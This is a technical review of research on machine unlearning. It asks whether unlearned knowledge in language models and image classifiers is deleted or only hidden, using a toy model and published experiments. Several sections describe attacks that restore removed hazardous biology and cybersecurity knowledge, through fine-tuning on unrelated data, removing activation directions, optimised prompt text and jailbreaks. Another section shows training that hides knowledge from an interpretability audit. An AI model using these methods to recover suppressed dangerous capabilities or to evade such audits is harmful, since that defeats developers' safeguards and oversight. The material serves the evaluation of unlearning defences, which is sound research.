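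*BLUR* (2025) builds these differences into a benchmark. Its fine-tuning sets have three levels of relevance to the forgotten material, and none contains the information needed to answer the test questions. For hazardous biology, the middle level is general college biology. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) adds the condition that a model retrained without the forgotten data should ideally not recover it from the same fine-tuning. If it does, the fine-tuning data must have supplied the answers or made them guessable.

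### Holding some facts back

The 20 people left out of the toy model's fine-tuning provide a cleaner test. All 100 people share one gate, so the first step raises the probability of the correct year to 52.5% for everyone, including those 20. In the reference model, fine-tuning on 80 people fills in only their rows of the table, so no amount of it provides answers for the other 20.

Now suppose the unlearned model has a separate gate for each person. Fine-tuning opens the gates for the 80 people in the training data and leaves the other 20 closed. After one step, all three models rank the correct answer first for those 80 people, but they differ in other ways.

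| Model before fine-tuning | Probability of the correct year, 80 trained people | Right top answers, 20 held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| Full table, one closed gate | 52.5% | 20 |
| Blank table, open gate | 25.02% | 0 |
| Full table, a closed gate for each person | 25.3% | 0 |

An evaluator who counted right answers among the 80 could not tell the models apart. Testing on the held-out people reveals the knowledge behind the shared gate, but not the 40 bits behind the 20 separate gates that stay closed. The evaluator could still detect those bits by putting those 20 people in the training data and timing how quickly their years return, because opening a gate takes fewer steps than learning a row from scratch.

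The held-out-fact test therefore works if one mechanism hides many facts, so that undoing it for some facts also undoes it for the rest. Experiments are needed to find out whether real unlearning methods hide facts this way.

### Deeb and Roger's experiment

Deeb and Roger ran most of their tests on Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, using four sets of multiple-choice questions:

- Years: the dates of major events of the 20th century.
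- MMLU: exam questions from many fields, which they grouped into categories that share little information.
- WMDP-Deduped: questions on hazardous biology and computer security. They cut 3,260 questions to 785 by removing those that test skills and those that resemble one another.
- Random Birthdays: the invented names and birth years, which the model first had to learn by fine-tuning.

The model had learned the first three kinds of fact in pre-training. In each run, the evaluators retrained the unlearned model on 628 of the forgotten facts and scored it on 157 others. The unlearning used plain sentences, but the retraining and scoring used multiple-choice questions, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format.

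They tested three unlearning methods: RMU, training on the wrong options, and gradient difference, which runs training in reverse on the forget set while training normally on the retain set. In the main comparison, they allowed each method to reduce the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep by at most 5%.

For the retraining, they tried six learning rates (which set the size of each training step) and up to six passes through the data, and kept the best result. They averaged two runs with different held-out facts, which left an uncertainty of up to 5.5 percentage points. Their measure of success is

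recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

with both accuracies taken on the held-out facts. Dividing by the retrained original allows for anything that retraining does to a model that never lost the knowledge, such as teaching it the question format.

On all three sets of pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, so most of the information had been hidden rather than removed. Stronger unlearning made little difference, even when it damaged the model's general ability. After RMU was applied to the Years set so heavily that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

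The ratio somewhat overstates recovery because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy. If the original scored 80% and the unlearned model 70.4%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained 83% of the accuracy above chance, which is still far from removal.

The result was different on Random Birthdays, where the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model scored nearly 100%, guessing would produce a rate of about 25%, so retraining recovered little with those methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make facts learned that way easier to remove. They had only one set of such facts, but they recommend that developers also test facts from pre-training, because fine-tuned facts can make an unlearning method look more robust than it is. This is a problem for evaluators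 who rely on invented facts, because a model may store them differently from the knowledge that developers want to remove.

To check that the birthdays were independent, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned any of them. Its best accuracy on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%. Choosing the best of many settings can raise a guessing model's accuracy somewhat above 25%, so the excess is weak evidence that the training birthdays helped the model predict the held-out ones.

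They also built a case where they could be confident that the facts were still in the weights. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, while training it to keep others so that it would hide particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy was then 35% on the unlearned birthdays and 82% on the others. Retraining raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%, and it worked without the many attempts they had needed to get the unlearning right.

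This result is evidence against the worry about separate gates, at least in one artificial case. A model that distinguishes between people may still hide their birthdays through shared weights. Deeb and Roger caution that more natural examples may behave differently.

They also tried RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material to prevent fine-tuning from restoring them. They split the material into parts with little information in common and searched a wider range of learning rates and training lengths than usual. With the best settings, the protected model did as well on the held-out questions after fine-tuning as the fine-tuned original did.

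Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test has limits. Searching for good settings takes a lot of compute. The test cannot certify that knowledge has been removed, and they expect it to miss facts that an unlearning method has hidden in separate parts of the model, such as different layers. It also needs facts that are independent of each other, so it cannot test a skill such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with others.

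### A check against readable weights

Kodama and colleagues could check relearning against the weights of their small networks because they could read the pattern for each combination of inputs directly in the weights. After making the networks unlearn one combination, they fine-tuned them on examples of that combination, of all combinations, or of only the others. They measured how long a network took to detect 80% of the cases of the forgotten combination.

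The tests covered two methods besides training in reverse. Task vectors involve fine-tuning a copy of the model on the unwanted material and subtracting the resulting change from the original weights. The other method trains a second network to imitate the first without any data on the target. The figures are medians over many networks, measured in training steps, with a limit of 60. The paper's tables call these steps epochs.

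| Unlearning method | Trained on the forgotten combination | Trained on all combinations | Trained only on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in reverse | 7 | 9 | 37; 54% of runs failed |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14; 17% of runs failed |
| New imitating network | 17 | All runs failed | All runs failed |

Task vectors, like training in reverse, had left the original patterns almost unchanged. But even the imitating network relearned the target from direct examples, so relearning this way does not establish that the knowledge was present. The methods differed only in how fast the network relearned, by a factor of less than three. Training on all combinations, as Golatkar and colleagues did with their images, showed a much clearer difference. The imitating network failed to learn the target within 60 steps even though the data included it. Kodama and colleagues suggest that its new way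 of storing the other combinations may leave little room for another.

Training only on the other combinations comes closest to a held-out-fact test. It produced no false alarms for the imitating network, but it missed the surviving pattern in more than half of the runs after training in reverse. In a second set of networks, where different combinations shared some inputs, it missed the pattern in only 17% of runs after training in reverse and in none after a task vector. However, it also produced false alarms in 6% of runs, where the imitating network recovered just before the limit. Overlap between the facts therefore made the test more sensitive but slightly less reliable as evidence that the original pattern had survived.

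Unrelated training could restore the target by accident if a small random change were enough to undo a shallow erasure. Kodama and colleagues therefore compared the direction the weights moved during recovery with the direction they had moved during unlearning. After task-vector unlearning, training on unrelated combinations moved the target's weights almost entirely along the same line (a fraction of at least 0.99, where 1 means exactly parallel). They conclude that recovery tends to restore the original storage pattern. The result is strong evidence against random drift but weaker evidence for a specific reversal, because the inputs in a combination play the same role, so many kinds of training would raise or lower their weights together.

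### Mistaking learning for recovery

In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) show that relearning tests can give large false positives. They trained image classifiers from scratch without one class, so the networks recognised none of its pictures. They then used five pictures of the class to adjust the part of each network that assigns labels. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the adjusted networks recognised an average of 39.6% of new pictures from the missing class. A network that has learned to tell many kinds of objects apart already computes features that help to identify another.

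They also devised a test that uses no real pictures. They feed random numbers into the network's last layer in place of activations and label the ones the network classifies with the least confidence as the forgotten class. They then retrain the last layer on these, together with examples that the network confidently assigns to the other classes. If unlearning only changed the boundaries between classes, this may restore the missing region. But the reference models also improved in this test.

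| Model | New pictures recognised: CIFAR-100, five real pictures | New pictures recognised: CIFAR-10, no real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, never saw the class | 39.6% | 32.7% |
| Unlearned by further training on the other classes | 26.3% | 32.0% |
| Unlearned with DELETE | 55.0% | 95.2% |
| Unlearned with Bad Teacher | 88.3% | 96.2% |

Of the three unlearning methods, further training on the other classes left no detectable excess over the reference models on average, whereas DELETE and Bad Teacher left a large one. Without the first row, an evaluator might conclude that all three had left much of the network's knowledge of the class intact. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a reference model that never saw that class. They also penalise errors on the other classes, because a network could label every picture of the forgotten class correctly by giving that label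 to everything.

A held-out-fact test can fail in a similar way if the facts are related. If first names correlate with birth years, fine-tuning on 80 people could teach the pattern even to a blank model, which would then do better than chance on the other 20. The evaluator can detect this by retraining a reference model on the same 80 people, as Deeb and Roger did in their birthday control.

Small flaws in the data can also change the result. In an earlier version of their paper, Deeb and Roger reported that retraining recovered the random birthdays after unlearning. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods.

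### Missing knowledge that is there

The simplest reason for a false negative is that the evaluator used the wrong settings. If the training steps are too small, the test ends before the knowledge becomes much more accessible, and if they are too large, training can damage the stored knowledge. The test format also matters. Hu and colleagues found that after unlearning with RMU, they could easily restore a model's correct answers to multiple-choice questions but could not effectively restore its ability to complete sentences on the same subject, so an evaluator who used only sentence completion would have missed the knowledge.

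How a model forgot can even reverse the effect of relearning. As a parallel from human memory, *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* describes an experiment in which people learned the positions of letters on an unusual keyboard. After a period of forgetting, relearning some of the positions helped them remember others. The paper explains a similar effect in simple neural networks, where every connection contributes to every association, so relearning some associations moves all the weights closer to their old values.

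That explanation assumes that forgetting came from random changes to the weights. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, prove that the effect reverses, on average, if forgetting shrinks all the weights towards zero. In their simulations, they trained a network with 100 weights on 100 associations, then multiplied every weight by the same factor *r* < 1. When the network relearned 50 of the associations, its error on the other 50 went up. The expected increase is proportional to (1 − *r*)², so relearning does more harm the more the weights have shrunk.

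The shrunken weights still contain all the associations, since multiplying every weight by 1/*r* would restore them. Relearning half of the associations instead adjusts the shared weights to suit that half, which shifts the other outputs by amounts unrelated to their correct values. A held-out-fact test would then give worse results after retraining even though nothing had been lost. The toy model avoids this problem because its single gate can rescale everything at once. Stone and Jupp worked with linear networks, so their theorem does not establish how often this happens in language models.

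Fine-tuning can also fail because of how the model stored the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Like the held-out-fact test, this measured whether training on some facts would make others accessible, but these models had not been through unlearning.

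When the training data contained one biography per person, always with the facts in the same order, the models could predict the first word or word fragment of each fact from the preceding text with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning, they also correctly answered nearly every question about the people in the fine-tuning data. But one of the models correctly answered only 9.7% of questions about the people left out of that data. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, probably because the birth date always came straight after the name. Larger models, more training and different fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem.

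Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to help explain the failure. When the model had read only a person's name and the words leading up to the birth date, a probe could identify the employer about 2% of the time. Just before the employer's name, after the model had read the earlier facts, the probe was right almost every time. The model had tied the employer to the preceding text of the biography instead of to the name alone, so it couldn't retrieve the employer when a question mentioned only the name.

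When each person had five biographies that differed in wording and in the order of facts, accuracy on the held-out people rose from 9.7% to 96.6%, and probes could read nearly all the facts from the activations as soon as the name had appeared. Different wording alone raised accuracy to only 41%, so the order mattered too.

The first model's weights contained the employers, since the model could supply them when given the rest of the biography. But an evaluator who fine-tuned the model only on questions and answers would have found almost no trace of them.

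## Models whose activations look empty but whose knowledge returns quickly

The toy model with its gate before the table shows no trace of a birth year in its activations, yet a few steps of fine-tuning restore the years. Real unlearning methods can have a similar effect by stopping a network from retrieving what it has stored, or by adding so much noise at an early layer that later layers can't recover what the question was about. Either way, the stored associations can survive in weights that unlearning barely changed.

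### Blocked retrieval

Each layer of a language model contains a component called an MLP, which works somewhat like the toy model's table. It compares its input with a set of stored patterns and gives each pattern a coefficient. Each pattern also has a value vector, a fixed list of weights that makes certain words more likely. The MLP adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient:

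output = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + … + *mₙvₙ*

The coefficients *m* are activations and change with the input, while the value vectors *v* are weights. Each of the thousands of coefficients acts as a gate on its value vector. If the coefficient is zero, the vector contributes nothing to later activations, whatever it stores.

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested which of these parts unlearning changes. They trained two 7-billion-weight models to unlearn ten well-known concepts, then restored one kind of component at a time from the original model. Their score is 0 if the restoration brings the model's predictions no closer to the original's and 1 if it makes them identical.

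| Restored from the original model | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, which carry information between words | Above 0.3 |
| Coefficients in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs | Above 0.9 at best |

They conclude that unlearning changes how the model retrieves knowledge and leaves the knowledge in the value vectors essentially unmodified. The result for the value vectors is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because when the gate in the toy model is closed, restoring the original table doesn't change the output, even if unlearning wiped the table. The result for the coefficients is more informative, because they can only work if the value vectors they multiply still work. But the coefficients came from a model that could give the answers, so they may have supplied part of each answer.

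### Noise that drowns the question

RMU fine-tunes a model to make its activations at one chosen layer match a large random vector on text about the forbidden subject. The vector stays the same throughout training. RMU also trains the model to keep its activations unchanged on all other text.

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, compared a public RMU model with the original, Zephyr-7B. On hazardous prompts, the two models' activations differed greatly from layer 8 onwards, where the RMU model's activations were also unusually large. Arditi and Chughtai describe RMU as flooding the model with "junk" on these prompts, which makes it write gibberish.

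A large vector can hide a small signal because models rescale their activations before using them. Suppose the toy model's input list has an extra position, 101, which the table does not use, and the model rescales the list to length 1 before the lookup. With the gate open and entries of 4 in the table, a question about person 17 gives the correct year a probability of 94.8%. If unlearning puts 100 in position 101, rescaling shrinks the 1 in position 17 to about 0.01. The correct year's score falls from 4 to 0.04 and its probability to 25.8%, barely better than guessing. The table has not changed, so setting position 101 back to 0 before the rescaling restores the original answer.

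Arditi and Chughtai tried the equivalent on the real model. They estimated the direction of the added vector and removed it from the activations, without further training. The model became coherent again and regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and about 45% of what it had lost on the matching set for computer security. They attributed the rest of the loss to a deeper effect of RMU that remains after this direction is removed.

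### Recovery from ten examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration that such knowledge can return quickly, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They used the same RMU model and made two others from Zephyr-7B. They made one with NPO, which trains a model away from the unwanted answers. For the other, they used DPO, a standard method of safety training, to teach the model to prefer refusals to hazardous answers. They then tried several ways to recover the knowledge. The figures are accuracies on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%.

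| Test | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 retain-set examples | – | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Specific directions removed from activations | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Specially optimised text before the question | – | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

Logit lens readings of the models' activations suggested that RMU had removed the most knowledge and DPO the least. But fine-tuning recovered more of the lost accuracy in the RMU model (92%) than in the DPO model (80%) or the NPO model (66%).

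The ten examples could not have taught the model the answers. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, so the RMU model's gain of 31.7 percentage points is about 400 more correct answers, or 40 for each example. The examples came from the retain set, which covers general biology and by definition does not overlap with the forget set. Łucki and colleagues chose this data because it has little mutual information with the hazardous material. The fine-tuning also changed accuracy on a broad set of exam questions by less than 2 points, so the gain did not come from the models getting better at answering questions in general.

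Two of the other tests did not change the weights. One removed a direction from the activations, which affects every question in the same way and so cannot give the model information about which of four options is correct. The other used optimised text, which was also the same for every question and which Łucki and colleagues had tuned on only six of them. Any knowledge that these tests brought back must already have been in the weights.

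They also improved on Arditi and Chughtai's result by removing a different direction at each layer. This recovered all of the lost accuracy, whereas removing one direction throughout the network brought accuracy to 54.2%, recovering about 70% of the loss. Much of what looked like deeper unlearning on the biology questions may therefore have been a limit of the earlier recovery method.

The study had no reference model that had never seen hazardous biology. A model can work out some answers from general biology, so part of the gain may have come from restored reasoning instead of stored hazardous facts. Multiple-choice accuracy can also overstate how useful the recovered model is. Some of the optimised texts restored most of the accuracy but not the ability to hold a conversation, and others led to fluent answers that were often wrong.

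### An audit of 398 models

Song and colleagues asked whether an unlearned model's activations can predict how easily its knowledge will return. They examined 398 public models, made with eight unlearning methods, that were supposed to have lost their knowledge of a group of fictional authors.

The J-Access audit uses questions that point to an author without naming them. It applies the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation tends to make the model say, to a range of middle and late layers. A question counts as a hit if part of the author's name appears among the top ten words at any layer and position checked. The audit leaves out questions where the model gives the name, because it is meant to detect knowledge the model does not express.

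If *A* is the share of hits, the score is

J-Access = (*A*(unlearned) − *A*(reference)) / (*A*(original) − *A*(reference))

A score of 0 means the name is no easier to find than in a reference model never trained on text about the authors, and a score of 1 means it is as easy to find as before unlearning.

Of the 398 models, 85% had more hits than the reference model, and for 73% the excess was statistically significant. The median score was 0.69 overall, 0.88 for RMU and 0.00 for NPO. Scores also varied among models made with the same method, so testing one model per method would have been misleading. The scores stayed stable when Song and colleagues refitted the lens to the unlearned models. The signal disappeared for similar authors that the models had never seen.

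They then ran held-out-fact tests on some of the models and on the reference model, with different authors in the training and test questions. They measured speed as the number of training steps until the average probability of the correct answers on the held-out questions reached half the original model's level. They measured extent as the share of held-out answers that returned, minus the reference model's share.

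| J-Access compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Steps to recovery | −0.70 |
| Extent of recovery | +0.35 |
| Extent, allowing for forgetting and general ability measured from outputs | +0.33 |
| Extent, among models made with the same method | +0.45 |
| Extent, among models that passed an output-based test of forgetting | +0.18 |

Models with higher scores recovered considerably faster and somewhat more fully. But the relationship was weak among models that had passed the usual tests, which matter most to a developer because they are the only ones it would normally consider releasing. A version of the audit that also looked for words from the answers did better, with a correlation of +0.71 among models made with the same method.

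The audit could not predict which facts would return. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the version Song and colleagues specified in advance scored 0.504. The probability the model gave the answer before fine-tuning was a slightly better predictor, at 0.582, and adding J-Access to the other predictors raised their score by only 0.0002.

Song and colleagues suggest that this happens because unlearning blocks a retrieval path that many facts share. A shared gate in the toy model would have this effect. A copy of the model with *g* = 0.1 gives the correct year a probability of 33%, and a copy with *g* = 0.3 gives it 52.5%, so the second copy starts closer to recovery. *g* helps predict how fast each copy will recover, but it can't be used to predict whose year will return first, because it is the same for all 100 people. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Random variation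 in fine-tuning, or an audit too crude to measure single facts, could also produce a result near chance.

### Training against the audit

If a high J-Access score predicts recovery, a developer might try to prevent recovery by training the model to score lower. Song and colleagues tested this by adding a training penalty for names that the lens could read, with three runs at each penalty strength.

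| Strength of penalty | J-Access | Unlearning Depth Score | Answers that returned after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |

The audit's score fell, but more of the knowledge came back. The Unlearning Depth Score, which measures erasure by patching activations into the original model, barely changed. Song and colleagues conclude that training had hidden the knowledge from the lens instead of deleting it.

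The toy model shows why such a penalty can fail. Suppose the gate comes after the table, and the developer penalises the model whenever a lens can read a birth year just before the gate. Training could reduce the penalty to zero by moving the gate in front of the table, or reduce it by rearranging the activations so that this lens misreads them. Either change could leave the table's contents intact, because the penalty depends only on what this lens can read.

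That explains why recovery did not fall, but not why it rose. Perhaps the penalty competed with the rest of the unlearning objective, so less of the training went into changes that would have slowed recovery. The penalty also lowered the models' general ability from 0.53 to 0.47. Each setting had only three runs, so the size of the increase in recovery is less certain than the penalty's failure to reduce it.

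### Would a better readout have found the knowledge?

These results suggest another explanation for why activations and relearning disagree. The researchers' readouts may have been too weak to detect knowledge that was in the activations all along.

The logit lens that Łucki and colleagues used is open to this objection. It compared only the scores for the letters A, B, C and D, so it could detect knowledge only after the model had started to turn it into a choice of letter. Lee and colleagues showed, with a fact that patching could still recover, that a fixed lens can also misread activations that unlearning has shifted. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features, and likewise report that most approximate unlearning methods leave information recoverable from intermediate layers.

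Song and colleagues' results also support the rival explanation. They compared models with shallow erasure to models with deep erasure, as measured by the Unlearning Depth Score. Each model was made with either RMU or gradient difference.

| Model | J-Access | Unlearning Depth Score | Answers that returned after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 69.5% |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.0% |
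| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |

The activation and relearning tests gave consistent results for all four models. The lens showed names in the shallow models, and relearning restored their knowledge. In the deep models, the lens showed almost nothing and relearning restored hardly any knowledge. RMU therefore does not always produce a model with empty activations and recoverable knowledge. The strength of the unlearning seems to matter at least as much as the method.

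The deep RMU model still doesn't prove removal, because the comparison includes no figure for its general ability and it may have been too damaged to answer anything. The deep gradient-difference model is better evidence, because its general ability (0.56) was higher than the shallow one's (0.44). But both deep models had learned about the invented authors through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such facts may be easier to remove than facts from pre-training.

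A better readout also cannot always show whether the answer is in the activations, because they may identify the subject without containing the answer. When the toy model's input has 100 in position 101, it still has 0.01 in position 17. A sensitive readout could use this to identify the person, but it would need its own copy of the table to find the birth year, so the birth year would come from the readout rather than the activations. Similarly, when researchers remove the RMU model's added vector, the later layers can identify the subject again and look up the answer in their own weights. This does not show that the answer was in the activations beforehand.

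### Reading the weights directly

Researchers can check whether unlearning changed the stored associations themselves, which avoids having to choose a readout for activations. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this for value vectors in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. They multiplied each vector by the model's unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does with activations, to see which words the vector makes more likely. For some vectors, most of the top words clearly belonged to one concept, such as Harry Potter.

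They called these concept vectors. To check that the models used them, they added noise to one vector at a time and kept a vector only if the model's answers about the vector's concept changed substantially while its answers about other concepts stayed similar. This left 285 vectors, 105 in a Llama model and 180 in OLMo, both with 7 billion weights. They then applied existing unlearning methods and compared each vector before and after.

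The results below are for Llama. Word overlap is the number of words that appear in both of the vector's top-200 lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one. Answer similarity compares the model's answers before and after unlearning, where 1 means identical wording. The last row shows results after the researchers damaged the concept vector itself by adding noise.

| Method | Cosine similarity of vector | Word overlap | Answer similarity, target concept | Answer similarity, other concepts |
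|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| NPO | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| Direct damage to the vector | 0.194 | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

The first three methods changed the answers greatly but left the vectors almost unchanged in both direction and length. RMU moved them by a distance of only 0.002, compared with 0.398 for one method that edits facts in the weights.

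For RMU, this is consistent with noise entering early. The concept vectors in Llama lie between layers 12 and 27, while the noise that Arditi and Chughtai found in Zephyr entered before layer 8. If RMU acts equally early in Llama, it can scramble the input to these vectors without changing them. A stronger version of RMU did change them, reducing the cosine similarity to 0.921.

Hong and colleagues (2025) also measured how strongly the models used ten of the vectors on questions about their concepts. The average coefficient was 2.50 in the original Llama model, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. An automated jailbreak raised the last two to 3.51 and 2.92, both above the original model's 2.50 without a jailbreak. This supports the blocked-retrieval explanation from the 2024 experiments and avoids the problem of copying activations from a model that knew the answers. But the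 coefficients had fallen only partway before the jailbreak, so the activations of these two models still contained much of the signal.

The method can miss knowledge stored elsewhere. After damage to a concept vector, the target answers still had a similarity of 0.532, which suggests that other weights also store the concept. Unlearning could have changed those weights without changing the concept vector. Hong and colleagues (2025) therefore treat changing these vectors as a minimum requirement for removal. They studied only concepts that were easy to locate.

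The evidence suggests that weak readouts explain many of the cases where activations looked empty, though not necessarily all. The RMU model that had unlearned hazardous biology remains the best candidate for a real gap. The logit lens and trained probes find little in RMU models of this kind, yet ten unrelated examples restored most of the accuracy. Song and colleagues and Lee and colleagues used their stronger readouts only on models that had forgotten invented authors, so testing patching or a refitted lens on the biology model could still change this conclusion.

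### What later work has confirmed

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly confirmed that unlearning is reversible and clarified when it is. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* tested six methods on two models, varying the learning rate and the number of unlearning requests. The table gives results for Yi-6B after 100 requests, with training in reverse as the unlearning method. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

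| Learning rate | Forget set after unlearning | Forget set after relearning | Retain set after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

At the two lower rates, accuracy collapsed but recovered completely. At the highest rate, it did not recover, but by then unlearning had destroyed the whole model. In the paper, "irreversible forgetting" means that only the forgotten material stays lost. None of the Yi-6B results after repeated requests clearly meets that definition, because performance on the retain set also suffered wherever accuracy on the forget set stayed well below its original level. Some of the relearning used the forgotten data, so a quick recovery does not by itself prove that the knowledge had survived. The results do show that a model that scores near zero after unlearning may later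 recover fully or not at all.

Other work has recovered knowledge without changing the weights. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how much each word of a question influences the answer. On questions about recent news, unlearned models still relied on the same words as the original model in 69.6% of the cases they answered correctly, but in only 35.4% of those they got wrong. Adding a phrase to the prompt that emphasised the original keywords recovered an average of 51.2% of the forgotten news answers and 30.7% of the forgotten Harry Potter answers, compared with 33.8% and 15.3% for another method.

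RMU resisted this approach better than most methods, with 9.5% and 14.3% recovered. That would make sense if RMU obscures the subject of the question with noise, since emphasising a word would not remove the noise. Zhang and colleagues chose the keywords using the original model and tried several combinations for each question, so some of the recovered answers may have been correct by chance.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector to the activations of models that had unlearned material in several languages. The vector recovered forgotten information, whereas random vectors gave much smaller and less consistent gains. The paper interprets this as a general direction of unlearning shared across languages, which again suggests that unlearning works through a common mechanism rather than by deleting each fact separately. The researchers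 tuned the vector's strength on the forget set, so the result estimates the most this method could recover, and someone without the forgotten data might recover less.

Two papers from 2026 suggest why fine-tuning reverses unlearning so easily. A model's activations vary much more along a few directions, called dominant components, than along the many others, called minor components. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that existing unlearning methods mainly change the dominant components, which relearning easily restores. *RepSelect* similarly finds that unlearning and later fine-tuning change the weights mostly along the same main directions. The toy model's shared gate is an extreme case because it is a single number.

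This could also explain why fine-tuning can bring back forgotten facts that its examples don't contain. The examples would only have to push the model along directions they share with the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* traces the return of forgotten content to one kind of similarity, syntax. Fine-tuning text can have the same form as a forgotten answer without containing any of its information.

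If this account is right, changing the minor components should make unlearning harder to reverse. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* tested such a method on hazardous biology, computer security and the dates of historical events. It reports that the models recovered significantly less of the unlearned knowledge than with existing methods, and kept their general abilities.

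## Models that resist relearning or never stored the fact, yet show it in their activations

An activation readout can also disagree with a relearning test by detecting a subject that the model relearns slowly or never learned. This can happen because general features distinguish a category the model has never seen from others, because the prompt supplies the fact, or because training has slowed relearning without removing the knowledge.

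### Categories a network never learned

Suppose a network learns to tell birds from cars with two features, wings and wheels. A bird produces the activations (1, 0) and a car (0, 1). The network was never trained on airplanes, but an airplane has both wings and wheels, so it produces (1, 1). A linear probe that adds the two numbers and checks whether the total exceeds 1.5 will pick out every airplane, although no weight in the network depends on airplanes.

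This fits the inequality for activations *A* and weights *W*, I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; W) + I(Y; X|W), where *Y* is whether the picture *X* shows an airplane. The picture alone determines *Y*, so the last term can be as large as H(Y) even when I(Y; W) is zero. A birth year is different because it can't be inferred from an invented name.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, measured the size of this effect in real image classifiers. They trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then used several unlearning methods to make them forget airplanes. They also trained reference networks without any airplane pictures. To probe a network, they replaced its last layer, froze the rest, and trained the new layer on all ten classes with the correct labels.

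| Network | Airplanes recognised by its own output | Airplanes recognised by the probe | Other classes recognised by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Reference, trained without airplanes | 0% | 45.1% | 98.3% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 98.1% |
| Unlearned with SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 97.5% |
| Unlearned with POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 98.1% |

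The useful baseline for the probe is the reference network's score. An evaluator who compared the probe with chance, which is 10% for ten classes, would conclude that the reference network knew about airplanes. On a scale from the reference (0%) to the original (100%), SCRUB kept about 2% of the difference, SSD 47%, Amnesiac 56% and POUR-P 72%.

Besides the nine other classes, pretraining on CIFAR-100 probably contributed to the 45.1% by supplying some of the general features. The original and reference networks both started from weights trained on that dataset, which has 100 classes of its own. A reference model has to share the original's starting weights, or the comparison will also include differences unrelated to the forgotten data.

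SCRUB matches the reference almost perfectly on this probe, but not on every readout. Yong and colleagues also compared the geometry of the activations, using the similarity measure CKA. On airplane pictures, ten separately trained reference networks had an average similarity of 0.800 to one another, typically ranging from about 0.78 to 0.84. SCRUB's similarity to them was only 0.517. None of the seven unlearning methods tested fell within the reference range.

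They then fine-tuned the networks on five airplane pictures and counted how many passes through the data each network needed to recognise 90% of new airplane pictures.

| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| Unlearned with SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| Unlearned with POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
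| Unlearned with SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

A probe finds airplanes more easily in the SSD and POUR-D networks than in the reference, and these networks also relearn airplanes sooner, so the tests agree. SCRUB's fast recovery is weak evidence of retained knowledge because the network had apparently started to classify everything as an airplane.

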